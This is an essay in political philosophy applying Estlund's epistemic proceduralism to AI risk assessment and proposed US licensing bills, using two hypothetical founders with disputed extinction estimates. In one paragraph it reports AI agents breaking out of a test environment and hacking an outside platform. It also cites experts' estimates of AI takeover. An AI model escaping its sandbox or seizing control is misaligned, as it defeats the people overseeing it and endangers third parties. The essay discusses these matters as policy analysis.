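# Epistemic Proceduralism and AI Risk Assessment: Justifying the Process Instead of the Verdict

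## Why disputed risk estimates are a problem for binding AI rules

Epistemic proceduralism is a theory in political philosophy about why people can have a duty to comply with decisions they believe are wrong. David Estlund, who developed it, holds that a decision is binding, even if it is wrong, when it comes from an acceptable procedure with some tendency to get things right. Estlund had democratic lawmaking in mind. AI risk assessment, which estimates how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe, raises the same problem in a harder form, because legislators are drafting rules while experts' estimates of that likelihood differ by a factor of 100. No published work appears to apply Estlund's test to AI risk assessment, so any attempt to do so is a reconstruction, even if it follows Estlund closely.

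Several drafts in the United States Congress come close to making it an offence to train the largest AI models without a licence. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set safety rules and a process for reviewing models. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from Sanders's office, lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) described the effect as a permit system in which the head of the agency would decide what counts as "advanced". Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, one of the bills compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), would require companies to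 get approval before releasing an advanced model.

Two founders run companies that would need the licence. One thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction this century, and the other thinks the chance is 0.1%. Both want humanity to survive and both want to ship products, so they have a fact-dependent policy disagreement, one that comes from different beliefs about the facts and not from different values. If licensing would halve the risk, it would lower it by five percentage points on the worried founder's estimate and by 0.05 points on the sceptical founder's. Multiplying by the number of lives at stake might favour the licence even on the lower estimate, because 0.05% of eight billion lives is four million. The sceptical founder replies that her 0.1% is a guess she gave because somebody insisted on a number, and that she would not base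 a criminal statute on it. She adds that nobody has shown her that licensing would lower the risk at all, let alone halve it.

Legal wording can hide this dispute without settling it. The July 2026 text of a third bill, *The Frontier Act* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute, in certain kinds of incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The definition quantifies the harm but not its likelihood, and the founders would read "material" very differently.

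### What has to be justified, and to whom

Legitimacy is the moral permissibility of making a rule and enforcing it on people, while authority is the power of a rule or body to create a moral duty to comply. A state could have legitimacy without authority if it may impose the licence on the sceptical founder but she has no duty to apply for it. Its inspectors might then do no wrong in shutting down her training run, even though she did no wrong in starting it. This distinction matters in practice for AI, since a regulator that cannot watch every data centre relies partly on developers who comply because they think they ought to.

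Public justification means justifying a coercive rule in terms acceptable to the range of people subject to it. An argument acceptable only to people who already put the risk at 10% does not meet this standard. When a rule rests on a risk assessment, its defenders can try to justify either the assessment's verdict or the procedure behind it. The verdict is the assessment's conclusion, such as a probability, a range, or a finding that risk exceeds a threshold. The procedure includes every step from framing the question to publishing the result.

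Politicians mostly defend the verdict. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) wrote that AI experts and industry executives "are delivering a clear message" about serious threats, and that Congress must heed their call. This gives the worried founder a reason to accept binding rules. The sceptical founder knows of experts who say the opposite and thinks they are right, so she would have to change her mind about the risk before she could accept Schiff's argument.

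Defending the procedure behind a rule does not require people who dispute the risk estimate to accept that it is correct. Two heirs who disagree about the value of a house can hire an appraiser, and the heir who finds the figure too low can still accept it as the basis for dividing the estate. The appraiser has to be competent as well as impartial, since a coin toss would also be impartial. The comparison fails in one important way, because the heirs agreed to the appraiser beforehand, whereas no federal agency will ask AI developers whether they consent to its methods. A process-based justification for AI rules has to work without that agreement.

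### The case against acting on the estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, explain why justification by verdict fails for AI. They start with legitimacy. A liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject", so a policymaker who restricts people's conduct because of a forecast owes them a reason. Someone offering odds on a horse race does not, because listeners can ignore the odds. The need for justification is greater when a policy imposes heavy burdens and distributes them unevenly. Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models openly, which would require the people who benefit from open models to give something up because of a speculative future danger.

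Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the rest of the essay that no existing estimate of extinction risk can justify binding AI rules. They see only three ways a forecaster might persuade a sceptic.

Induction estimates a risk from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, and choosing different records might change the estimate by about 20%. Forecasters have tried to estimate the risk of human extinction from AI by comparing it with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is relevant to the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people will lose control of it.

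Deduction works from a trusted model of how the world behaves. It suits asteroids well because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and can use physics to estimate what size of impact would wreck global agriculture. No such model exists for AI. Some researchers have tried to calculate how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it matches the brain, but those assumptions are far shakier than the asteroid ones and do not address the risk of losing control of AI.

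The remaining basis for an estimate is subjective judgement, where forecasters give a number and ask others to trust it. These numbers differ by orders of magnitude, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record of forecasting elections or wars does not show skill at forecasting AI risk.

They suspect that the published risk estimates are too high, but their conclusion does not depend on the risk being low. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and instead choose policies that fit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They also put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom, who must justify the risk estimate.

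A presumption in favour of liberty explains part of that asymmetry, but the essay also claims that restrictions on development are likely to increase existential risk. A reader commenting under the essay asked, with good reason, how anyone could be confident of that if forecasts are as unreliable as the authors believe. The worried founder could reasonably reject the claim that a licence would increase the risk, just as the sceptical founder rejects the 10% estimate. He might add that, with no licence in force, other companies expose him to a danger that nobody has justified to him either.

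### Tokson's reply

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024), a law professor at the University of Utah, first objected that if governments took the principle seriously, it would invalidate "a massive swath of current laws" and prevent most new regulation. This objection succeeds against the principle as worded, because reasonable people reject the factual beliefs behind many ordinary rules, and that does not make the rules illegitimate.

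Narayanan and Kapoor could narrow their requirement. They already allow that lower-stakes measures, such as preparing for economic disruption, need not satisfy every reasonable person. They could add that an air-pollution regulator, unlike an AI forecaster, can point a doubter to methods the doubter trusts elsewhere. The narrower requirement would not rule out most existing law. It would also need an account of which doubters count as reasonable, which the essay does not give.

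Tokson also points out that policymakers acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification when they could only estimate or guess at the risks. He concedes that the uncertainty about AI is greater. Precedent alone shows only that governments act this way, but few people would call all of those rules illegitimate, so anyone who demands a defensible number before any restriction needs to explain how that demand fits these cases.

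Under such uncertainty, Tokson recommends maximin, the rule of picking the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. If the worst case without regulation is extinction and the worst case with it is slower innovation, maximin favours regulation, and nobody has to supply a precise probability. But he applies the rule only where a technology creates a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe, since otherwise it would forbid almost everything, and the sceptical founder disputes that the risk is nontrivial. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions might themselves raise the risk, then extinction is the worst case with or without regulation, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either.

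To show that the risk is substantial, Tokson cites a survey in which, on his reading, a majority of AI experts gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equivalent. Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should ignore such surveys, partly because the researchers who answer may differ from those who do not. Tokson also denies that experts have no basis for their figures. He argues that a forecaster can estimate the probability of each part of an extinction scenario and multiply them, because each part has precedents. AI already outperforms people in many narrow domains. Existing systems have pursued the wrong goal, such as one that learned to sort data quickly by deleting it. Since humans came to dominate the planet's ecosystems, other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate.

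The multiplication is sound, but it does not make the answers converge. Take some invented figures:

| | Superintelligent AI arrives | It is misaligned, if it arrives | Extinction follows, if it is misaligned | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried founder | 80% | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| Sceptical founder | 20% | 10% | 5% | 0.1% |

The founders' estimates differ by a factor of four or five at each step, as one would expect of two informed people working from loose analogies, and their final estimates are a hundredfold apart. Tokson's precedents give each founder something to reason from, which is more than Narayanan and Kapoor allow, but the sceptical founder could still reasonably reject any figure drawn from them.

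### The disagreement in 2026

That exchange took place in 2024. AI has advanced a great deal since then, but the experts still disagree. On 16 November 2026, Paul Christiano gave an interview to Patel (2026), published as *Paul Christiano*. Christiano helped invent the technique of training AI models on human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board. Speaking as a private citizen, he put the chance of an AI takeover within a year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". By a takeover he means that AI systems with their own goals are in control and that people trying to stop them would fail, according to the Toronto lecture quoted by Wells (2026) in *Driverless*. In a September post, Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at above 10%. Marcus (2026) reproduced that post in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all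 humans* to disagree with its general message, and told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030.

Other senior researchers are more dismissive. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 1 October 2026). The machine-learning pioneer Michael I. Jordan told the French newspaper *Libération* that "superintelligence" is a science-fiction term (Cerf, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, 4 October 2026).

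New evidence has not settled the dispute. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Sanders cites such incidents as proof that companies are losing control of their technology, while LeCun attributes the same events to badly built sandboxes and "totally preventable" failures of human oversight.

These experts are also answering different questions. Christiano's figure is for a takeover within a year, and Hubinger's is for everyone's death within ten. LeCun gives no figure, and Jordan objects to the vocabulary used to ask for one. Some of the apparent disagreement would disappear if they all answered the same well-defined question, though it is unclear how much. Choosing that question is already part of a procedure.

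### A third option

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the state may not restrict AI development on the basis of a risk estimate that nobody can justify to a sceptic. Tokson concludes that it may, because expert estimates combined with a cautious decision rule are good enough. Both sides make the state's authority to restrict AI depend on the verdict, whether that is a percentage or only a finding that the risk is substantial. Neither side asks whether the process of reaching the verdict could justify the restriction.

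Both come close to it. Narayanan and Kapoor want every forecast to include a clear account of the process and evidence behind it, but only so that policymakers can judge whether to believe the forecast. Tokson wants policymakers to listen when most experts in a field warn them. That is also advice about whom to believe, and the sceptical founder can still ask who picked the experts and exactly what question they answered.

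Under a process-based justification, she could keep her 0.1% estimate, but she would have to accept that a body is fit to decide what the law will assume if it chose its experts on stated criteria, tested their judgement where possible, heard the case for a low estimate and published its reasons. The worried founder would have to accept this too. If the body settled on 0.2% and Congress dropped the licence, he would have to live with a danger he considers fifty times greater. He may well doubt that any existing institution has earned that much deference. Christiano told Patel that today's risk assessment and governance are probably too immature to spot trouble as it begins and respond properly.

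## How a procedure can bind people who think its answer is wrong

Suppose Congress created a risk-assessment body that had earned as much deference as any institution could. The founder it ruled against would still want to know why its competence meant anyone should obey it. Estlund (2008) asks the same question about governments in *Democratic Authority*, and he rejects the obvious answer that the people who know best should be in charge.

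Knowing what should be done does not give someone the authority to order it. Estlund calls the assumption that it does the "expert/boss fallacy", and his reply to the expert is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Nobody would put a life-or-death medical decision to a vote, but that does not show that experts should run politics, because a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, and most citizens have never consented to their government. If Christiano is right about the chance of an AI takeover, developers who ignore him are making a terrible mistake. That would not entitle him to order the sceptical founder to stop a training run, because she does not believe that he is right.

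A dissenter's disbelief counts even if she is wrong. Estlund compares it with religious disbelief. One faith may well be true, with all its political implications, but people outside it do not realise that. He thinks the state may not coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine even if the pope "has a pipeline to God's will". He does not give every objector a veto, since the objections of the crazy or the vicious carry no moral weight. Under his qualified acceptability requirement, a political justification must be acceptable from every qualified point of view. He largely leaves open which views qualify.

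Lister (2010) points out in *Liberal Foundations of Democratic Authority* that the requirement covers facts as well as values. Therefore, neither "the risk is at least 10%" nor "this panel is reliable" can serve as a premise for a binding rule if a qualified person rejects it.

### Why fairness and correctness both fall short

Estlund (2009) argues in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that fairness alone is not enough to explain why democracy binds people. Appealing only to each person's equal say would avoid arguments about who knows best, but a coin toss is just as fair, because nobody has any more chance than anyone else of changing the result. It also costs far less than an election. Hardly anyone would accept laws made this way, and Estlund infers that people value voting partly because they expect voters' views to be more intelligent than a random choice. If a regulator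 tossed a coin each January to decide whether AI developers needed a licence that year, neither founder would have a reason to comply, even though the regulator had treated them identically.

The opposite approach makes authority depend on getting the answer right. Estlund calls this a correctness theory, and he thinks it fails because every real procedure makes mistakes. If laws bound people only when they were correct, the many democratic laws that are unjust or otherwise mistaken would have no authority. People who disagreed about the right answer would also disagree about whether they had to obey, so the law could not settle their dispute. The sceptical founder, convinced that the risk was below the threshold, would conclude that the licensing law did not bind her.

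Jean-Jacques Rousseau tried to defend the correctness theory by asking outvoted citizens to conclude that they had been mistaken. Estlund thinks this is too much to ask and sides with John Rawls, who wrote that citizens submit their conduct to democratic authority but not their judgement.

Epistemic proceduralism focuses on the procedure, as the fairness view does, but also makes a modest demand for epistemic value, meaning a tendency to reach correct answers. The procedure has to do better than chance and be the most accurate, or close to it, of those that people can defend in terms acceptable to every qualified point of view. More accurate procedures may exist, but the state must not impose them if qualified people reasonably doubt their accuracy.

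Estlund illustrates the result with an unjustly high tax on him. The legislature heard his objections and answered them badly. He still has to pay the tax, as long as it leaves him able to live a decent life.

### The jailer and the wrong conviction

Estlund's model is the criminal trial. If a jury acquits someone, other people have a duty not to punish him privately, and if it convicts him, the jailer has a duty not to let him go. Neither duty seems to depend on the verdict being correct, because otherwise vigilantes and jailers could act on their own opinion of each case.

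In *On Following Orders in an Unjust War* (2007), Estlund imagines a jailer, Jason, who has watched a trial on television. The court followed fair rules and the jurors tried honestly to get it right, but they overlooked evidence that cleared the defendant, and Jason knows that the man is innocent. Jason could let him escape his 20-year sentence by looking the other way, and nobody would know he had done it on purpose. Estlund holds that Jason is permitted, and even obliged, to keep the man locked up. For readers who hesitate, he offers a milder version in which the man did embezzle $1,000, but any sentence over five years is indefensible and the court has imposed 20. Few people think the jailer should open the cell after year five, although the man has by then served the longest sentence that could be defended.

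Estlund then replaces the trial with a vote to find out what creates the duty. Citizens decide whether to imprison the defendant, and they can vote for any reason, such as a business rivalry or a family feud with him. Everyone has one vote, including the defendant, so the process is about as fair as it could be. But the jailer now has no excuse for holding an innocent man. In the original case he could answer that the court had made a competent effort to establish guilt, but here nobody has tried to. Under what Estlund calls the honest mistake standard, people can have a duty to carry out a mistaken decision if it came from a real and reasonably capable attempt to get the answer right.

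If the verdict is that the risk exceeds the threshold, the sceptical founder is in the jailer's position, because she has to carry out a decision she believes is wrong. If the verdict is that it does not, the worried founder is in the position of the would-be vigilante. He may keep warning people and may refuse to build dangerous models himself, but he may not sabotage his competitors' data centres.

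Some philosophers reject the jailer example. Jeff McMahan argues that some acts, such as executing a person one knows to be innocent, are too objectionable for even a just institution to make permissible. Estlund replies that critics must either let jailers free anyone they think innocent or explain why the case is different only when the punishment is death. He later concedes, in *The Weight of Authority in War* (2025), that each side relies on intuitions the other does not share. The example therefore persuades only people who already think the jailer should keep the door locked.

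A needless licence is much easier to bear than 20 years of wrongful imprisonment, so the sceptical founder has less to complain about than the prisoner. But the worried founder could not say that a mistaken all-clear is easier to bear than the prisoner's sentence.

### Where the duty stops

Estlund does not think a good procedure can make every order binding. Authority, in his view, has a range of error, and an order can fall outside it in two ways. The order may be far from what would be just even if the facts were as the authority states them. No court can oblige a jailer to boil a prisoner in oil, however guilty the prisoner is. Or the finding of fact may be far from a reasonable conclusion from the evidence. A panel that announced a 90% risk after all its witnesses had argued for less than 1% would probably fail in this second way.

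In the case closest to AI, which concerns a disputed threat, Estlund imagines an American soldier in 2003 who believes, with good reason, that Iraq has no dangerous weapons and gives terrorists no serious support. Estlund assumes for the sake of argument that the American political system meets the honest mistake standard. The soldier must then obey even if the government's assessment is mistaken, as long as it is not too unreasonable, but he may refuse, and perhaps must, if it is utterly irrational or dishonest. A developer could likewise disregard a risk finding that officials had invented to protect a favoured company, even if the officials had followed every formal step.

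The duty also allows the jailer to contest the sentence before carrying it out, or to resign with due notice. Estlund leaves open a narrow exception for a jailer who saw the crime and knows that someone else committed it, because people with many different views could accept an exception for eyewitnesses but not one for everybody who feels sure.

AI developers may claim something like an eyewitness's knowledge, since they hold internal test results that outsiders don't see. Estlund suggests that disobedience might be permissible if a person has reason to believe the authority missed a consideration that would have left its decision without justification, and this principle could apply to developers. A developer who relied on it would first have to hand over the results, because her duty to contest the verdict comes before any right to ignore it.

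A more troubling exception for the worried founder is Estlund's claim that authority must lapse at some level of severity. Estlund's example is an order that would contribute to the imminent collapse of civilisation if carried out, which is close to what the founder fears. But Estlund stipulates that the collapse will happen, whereas the founder estimates a 10% chance of it over the rest of the century. The founder also contributes much less to the danger by leaving a competitor alone than he would by building the system himself. Given these differences, he probably still has a duty not to sabotage anyone if his estimate is 10%. It is much harder to say whether he would if it were 60%, and Estlund declines to specify the level at which authority lapses.

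### Accepting the procedure without believing the verdict

A trial's guilty verdict gives Jason, the jailer, a moral reason to keep the prisoner locked up even if Jason doesn't believe he is guilty. Jason may have better evidence than the jury. Someone who grew up with the defendant, for instance, may know that the crime is out of character. Estlund adds that the jailer's duty can survive even if his total evidence, including the trial's reliability, favours innocence.

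For moral questions Estlund goes further. He imagines a deck of 1,000 cards, each bearing a moral claim, of which 999 are true. Someone draws the claim that physician-assisted suicide is sometimes permissible. Estlund thinks she could accept that the claim is almost certainly right and still decline to adopt it as her own view. He admits that this is puzzling, and that the same attitude does not seem to make sense for factual claims. The size of the risk from AI is a factual matter, so a founder who thinks the procedure is reliable cannot simply set its verdict aside. She has to move her own estimate towards it, by an amount she can work out using probability theory.

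Suppose a licensing law takes effect if the risk of an AI catastrophe this century exceeds 1%. The sceptical founder estimates the risk at 0.1%, but she thinks there is a 5% chance that a correct reading of the evidence would put it above the threshold. She also grants that the procedure gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether the risk is above or below the threshold. The procedure then returns the verdict "exceeds".

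In 1,000 cases where she would give the same 5% estimate, she should expect the risk to exceed the threshold in 50. The procedure would correctly report "exceeds" in 40 of those and mistakenly report it in 190 of the other 950. Only 40 of the 230 "exceeds" verdicts would be right, or about 17%. This verdict should therefore more than triple her estimate, but she should still think the verdict is probably wrong.

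The worried founder is 95% sure that the risk exceeds 1%. If the verdict is "below", the same arithmetic leaves him about 83% sure.

| | Chance that the risk exceeds the threshold, before the verdict | After an "exceeds" verdict | After a "below" verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical founder | 5% | 17% | 1% |
| Worried founder | 95% | 99% | 83% |

Each founder accepts that the procedure is good, gives its verdict the weight it deserves, and still thinks it has probably made a mistake this time, which is neither inconsistent nor stubborn. On Estlund's theory, the loser can keep that opinion but must still comply, whereas a correctness theory would release the loser from any duty.

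The sceptical founder might object that always answering "below" would be a better procedure. She expects it to be right 95% of the time, against 80% for the official one. But the worried founder expects her rule to be right only 5% of the time, and he could propose, on equally good grounds, always answering "exceeds". The official procedure is the only one of the three that both founders expect to do better than a coin toss. For this reason, Estlund looks for the most accurate procedure that every qualified person can accept, rather than the one a particular person considers most accurate.

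A procedure that is right 80% of the time should change some minds. Its verdict multiplies the odds of its answer by four, so anyone who gave the claim more than a 20% chance beforehand should think an "exceeds" verdict is more likely right than wrong. The procedure would have to be right more than 95% of the time to bring the sceptical founder to that point. These results depend on the 80%, which is an invented figure, and both founders would have to keep trusting that figure after a verdict that looked wrong to them.

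Even the panel need not believe its own verdict. Estlund describes a university committee whose three members must decide whether a candidate for tenure excels at both teaching and research. One member approves only of her teaching, another only of her research, and the third approves of both. A majority finds her excellent at each, but only one member votes to give her tenure. Estlund sees no problem, because the committee has to make a decision and need not form a coherent group opinion. An AI panel that voted separately on whether dangerous systems would arrive and whether safeguards would fail could end up in the same position. Its verdict would be harder to defend than the committee's if it also had to publish its reasons, since the losing founder would notice that the reasons did not support the conclusion.

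### Authority without anyone's consent

Jason chose to work as a jailer, but AI developers have not agreed to anything. John Locke argued that people consent to a state by enjoying its benefits. Estlund objects that they could then consent without realising it, when the point of requiring consent is to let people choose whether to be under an authority.

Estlund offers a different basis for authority in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent* (2005). Some moral obligations "simply befall us", such as the duty to help someone in need, which we have whether or not we agreed to it. The usual view is that a duty to obey, by contrast, always requires consent. On that view, consent can be void, as when someone agrees at gunpoint, but every refusal is valid, however bad the reasons for it. Estlund thinks a refusal can be void too. Suppose a friend who has recently helped you a great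 deal badly needs help cleaning his garage, and it would be wrong of you to refuse to work under his direction. Estlund sees no reason why wrongly refusing should free you from the duty. He calls this normative consent, meaning authority that arises because refusing consent would have been wrong.

People can be bound even if nobody asked for their consent. The chance to refuse would matter only if refusing would have freed them from the procedure's authority, and a wrongful refusal would not have.

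Estlund restricts normative consent to authority. It can put people under a duty, but it does not permit anyone to do anything to them. If you wrongly refuse to lend him your car, he still may not take it, and nobody may ever disregard a refusal of sex. For AI, normative consent could explain why the sceptical founder has a duty to apply for the licence, but not why the state may imprison her for failing to. The prison terms in the Sanders and Casar bill would therefore need a separate justification.

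Estlund still has to show that refusing would be wrong. He starts with criminal justice. A world without public courts would be a humanitarian disaster on the scale of world poverty, and everyone has some duty to help prevent it. Part of the solution is for people to commit to respecting the courts' decisions. He argues that anyone offered the chance to make this commitment would be wrong to decline, because it is so valuable. He thinks the same argument applies to the citizens of a democracy that tends to produce just laws.

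The philosopher Henry Richardson raised two doubts about this, which Estlund (2011) tries to answer in *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson*. One is that a promise nobody made, in a situation that never arose, seems irrelevant to what real people owe. Estlund replies that his opponents brought in the hypothetical themselves when they objected that citizens never had a chance to refuse, so it is fair to ask what a refusal would have achieved.

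Richardson also pointed out that in a functioning democracy most people already expect one another to obey the law, perhaps out of ordinary social trust, so a promise from each of them might add nothing. Estlund answers that people would obey more if they believed they had a duty to, and he calls the difference the compliance gap. He cites an official estimate that the United States lost $353 billion to domestic tax evasion in 2001, and guesses that many evaders think their conduct is justified. The estimate shows that evasion is extensive, but nobody knows how much of it a sense of duty would prevent, and Estlund presents his answer as a conjecture.

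William Edmundson (2011) makes a more basic objection in *Consent & Its Cousins*. He argues that substitutes for consent, such as normative consent, share too few of the special powers consent has in everyday life to establish a duty to obey the state. He imagines a rich man who wrongly refuses to give a starving man the $5 bill in his hand. If a wrongful refusal counts as consent, the money should already belong to the starving man, which seems absurd. Estlund agrees that this would be absurd, but replies that a transfer of property lets someone take things from another person, which normative consent never does.

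The reply answers the example better than it answers the complaint, because Estlund still has to explain why a duty to obey should arise more easily than a transfer of five dollars, even though obeying a government can require far more of a person.

Another of Edmundson's characters is George "Foghorn" Wilson, an ageing actor who shouts instructions after a plane crash. The passengers ought to follow him because someone has to coordinate them, yet he seems to have no authority. Estlund replies that they can stop following Foghorn as soon as he leads them the wrong way, whereas real authority survives some mistakes. An AI regulator that developers obeyed only because it was a convenient focal point would be in Foghorn's position. It would no longer bind the sceptical founder once it issued a verdict she thought was wrong.

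Licensing also raises a difficulty that criminal justice does not. Almost everyone agrees that life without courts would be terrible and can therefore see why the commitment matters, but the sceptical founder does not agree that AI is dangerous. If the duty to commit depends on the size of the risk, the argument assumes what she denies. Its defenders would have to appeal to something she can accept, such as the need for a common answer when every developer's choices could affect everyone else. She may reply that a free market already copes with many such disagreements.

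### Dropping the correct answer

The philosopher Fabienne Peter defends a rival view, "pure epistemic proceduralism", that avoids some of these burdens. It drops the standard of correctness outside the procedure, so the procedure does not have to tend towards correct answers. Peter argues that a democratic decision gets its legitimacy from fair and inclusive deliberation in which people treat one another as sources of knowledge and take criticism seriously.

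Peter's view is attractive for AI risk assessment because nobody can check a panel's accuracy against a list of past AI catastrophes. It would let the panel's defenders point instead to things outsiders can observe, such as who took part and whether the panel answered its critics.

Estlund rejects the closely related view that a procedure's value lies in recognising good reasons. If those reasons are good by some standard outside the procedure, then a procedure that responds to them will usually tend towards better results, so the view's defenders are still relying on accuracy. They could reply that deliberation improves people's understanding without much changing the outcome. Estlund compares this to letting pupils plan their own school dance, where they learn something from weighing the options and it hardly matters if the dance is no better. He doubts that this sort of value is enough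 to justify the laws of a whole society.

The objection is stronger for AI risk than for most political questions. Reasonable people can doubt whether there is a correct level of income tax apart from what a fair process would choose, but whether advanced AI would escape human control does not depend on how anyone deliberates about it. If a panel listened respectfully to everybody but had no tendency to get the answer right, the sceptical founder would have no more reason to stop her training run than if the panel had tossed a coin. Peter's conditions are still useful, because inclusion and serious criticism might make a panel more accurate. Meeting them would then be evidence of the procedure's epistemic value, but could not replace it.

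### The argument for AI risk assessment

None of these works by Estlund discusses AI, but his reply to Richardson argues for democratic authority in nine steps, and a similar argument for AI risk assessment can follow the same pattern. Several steps rest on what Estlund calls "provisional leaps", claims he adopts to see what a theory could do with them and defends mainly by answering objections. That is a reasonable way to explore a theory, but the sceptical founder could fairly ask for more support before anyone based a criminal statute on it.

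1. **Whether the risk from AI exceeds the action threshold is a question with a correct answer, whatever any procedure concludes.** This needs an account of what makes a verdict correct. If no catastrophe happens, that does not prove that a 10% estimate was wrong.

2. **The procedure answers this question better than chance.** Its defenders need evidence of accuracy on AI risk itself or on questions similar enough to count. The 80% in the founders' example is only an assumption.

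3. **Every qualified point of view can accept that the procedure beats chance, and no procedure that they could all accept is clearly more accurate.** Someone has to say which points of view are qualified without excluding people merely for giving a low or a high estimate. Someone also has to compare the procedure with its rivals, including an ordinary vote in Congress with no formal assessment.

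4. **People who disagree about the risk still have a pressing need for a common answer and for a shared commitment to act on it.** The founders need a reason for this that does not assume the risk is high. Without one, the analogy with criminal justice breaks down.

5. **Because of this need and the procedure's acceptable accuracy, it would be wrong to refuse consent to its authority.** A defender must weigh the burdens on both sides. A licence might ruin the sceptical founder's company, while the worried founder might have to live with a danger that he considers intolerable.

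6. **A wrongful refusal does not block authority, and neither does the lack of any chance to refuse.** This is normative consent, and it still lacks a full answer to Edmundson.

7. **People therefore have a duty to comply with a rule that rests on the procedure's verdict, even if the verdict is wrong, provided that the mistake is honest and within the range of error.** The range needs limits that people can apply in advance, and a legitimate lawmaker has to connect the verdict to the rule, since a panel that finds a risk of 2% has not thereby decided that anyone needs a licence.

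8. **The state may enforce the rule.** Normative consent cannot supply this permission. The case for enforcement has to satisfy the qualified acceptability requirement in its own right, including for the penalties.

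## Which objections can block a procedure

Anyone who defends an AI risk panel on Estlund's terms has to show that it is acceptable to every qualified point of view, which requires knowing whose objections count and what those people may object to. The sceptical founder disputes a factual claim, and some philosophers who support public justification think it should not apply to factual claims at all.

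### Whether factual objections count

Public justification began as an answer to religious conflict, in which people could not convert one another but still had to live under the same laws. Harry Brighouse argued that the state should avoid relying on controversial moral claims but may rely on controversial factual ones. According to *The Liberal Duty of Factual Justification* (Bellolio, 2025), he reasoned that people may have to change their identities to change their moral beliefs, but not to change their factual ones. Lister similarly wrote in 2007 that disputes about supply and demand do not raise the moral concern that a law based on one idea of salvation does.

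If Brighouse is right, the sceptical founder has no complaint, because she shares the worried founder's values and the state may adopt whatever estimate it likes. Bellolio points out that, on this view, a president who called climate change a hoax could refuse to act on it, and nobody could object that he had failed to justify his premise. A government could also put the risk from AI at 90% or at zero without justifying either figure.

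Other philosophers set factual disputes aside because they think experts can settle them. People of different religions do not accept one another's clergy, but most agree that a doctor should decide how to treat a patient. On this view, someone who rejects the experts' answer is mistaken, and the state need not accommodate her. This is plausible for whether the climate is warming, but it does not help with AI. LeCun is not worried "at all" about extinction, while Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, and a government cannot defer to both.

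Bellolio argues that the state has a "liberal duty of factual justification", which requires it to justify the factual premises of coercive laws just as it must justify the moral ones. A law usually needs both and fails if either is missing. He borrows an example from the historian Yuval Noah Harari. For centuries the Catholic Church claimed political power in Europe under a decree of the emperor Constantine. The claim depended on a moral premise, that people ought to respect ancient decrees, and a factual one, that Constantine had issued this decree. Scholars later discovered that someone at the papal court had forged it in the eighth century, and the claim collapsed even though people still accepted the moral premise.

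The disagreement in the founders' case is entirely about the factual premise, so it would be strange if the state had to justify only the premise that nobody disputes.

Bellolio also replies to Brighouse directly, arguing that factual beliefs are often part of people's identities. Christianity depends on the historical claim that Jesus rose from the dead, and an American's opinion of climate science now signals her political camp. Opinions about AI risk may go the same way. The sceptical founder does not need this argument, though. If she could go to prison for an unlicensed training run, she has a serious interest in whether the reason for the licence is true, even if her opinion of AI is not part of her identity.

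Bellolio's most contentious claim is that the state owes a justification even to many people who reject well-established science. These people are often sincere, and some reason as well as anyone else but trust the wrong authorities, which makes them "epistemically unlucky" rather than unreasonable. The state can owe them a justification without adopting their opinions. He leaves open what would count as an adequate justification.

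### What makes a factual claim acceptable

Rawls allowed citizens to appeal to "the methods and conclusions of science when these are not controversial", but did not explain whether he meant controversial among scientists or among the public. In *Scientific Facts and Methods in Public Reason*, Jønch-Clausen and Kappel (2016) took the interpretation they found most plausible, examined various ways to justify the restriction within Rawls's theory, and concluded that none worked.

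Kappel (2021), in *Science as Public Reason and the Controversiality Objection*, argues that a factual claim can support public policy if and only if the experts in the relevant, well-functioning scientific institutions agree on it. Some sincere, rational and well-informed citizens will still reject the claim. Kappel concedes that not every minimally rational person can accept this standard, but he keeps it on the grounds that there are good philosophical reasons for it. He calls this position dogmatism.

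Estlund could not give that answer to a dissenter with a qualified point of view. Kappel's standard would also leave an AI panel with very little it could use. Experts do not agree on either 10% or 0.1%, so neither founder's estimate could support a law.

Ward and Creel, in *To Hedge or Not to Hedge*, would admit a scientific claim if shared standards of evaluation justify it. These standards are rules about evidence and inference that people would accept if they had a basic level of information and reasoning ability. Ward and Creel reject consensus as the test because governments sometimes have to act before it exists, as they did on masks and school closures early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and because industries can manipulate it. Tobacco companies delayed a consensus on lung cancer by paying researchers to spread doubt, and an industry can also buy a premature consensus that its new drug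 works. Rawls applied his limits only to constitutional essentials and basic justice, which might not include an AI licence, but Ward and Creel apply theirs to ordinary policy too.

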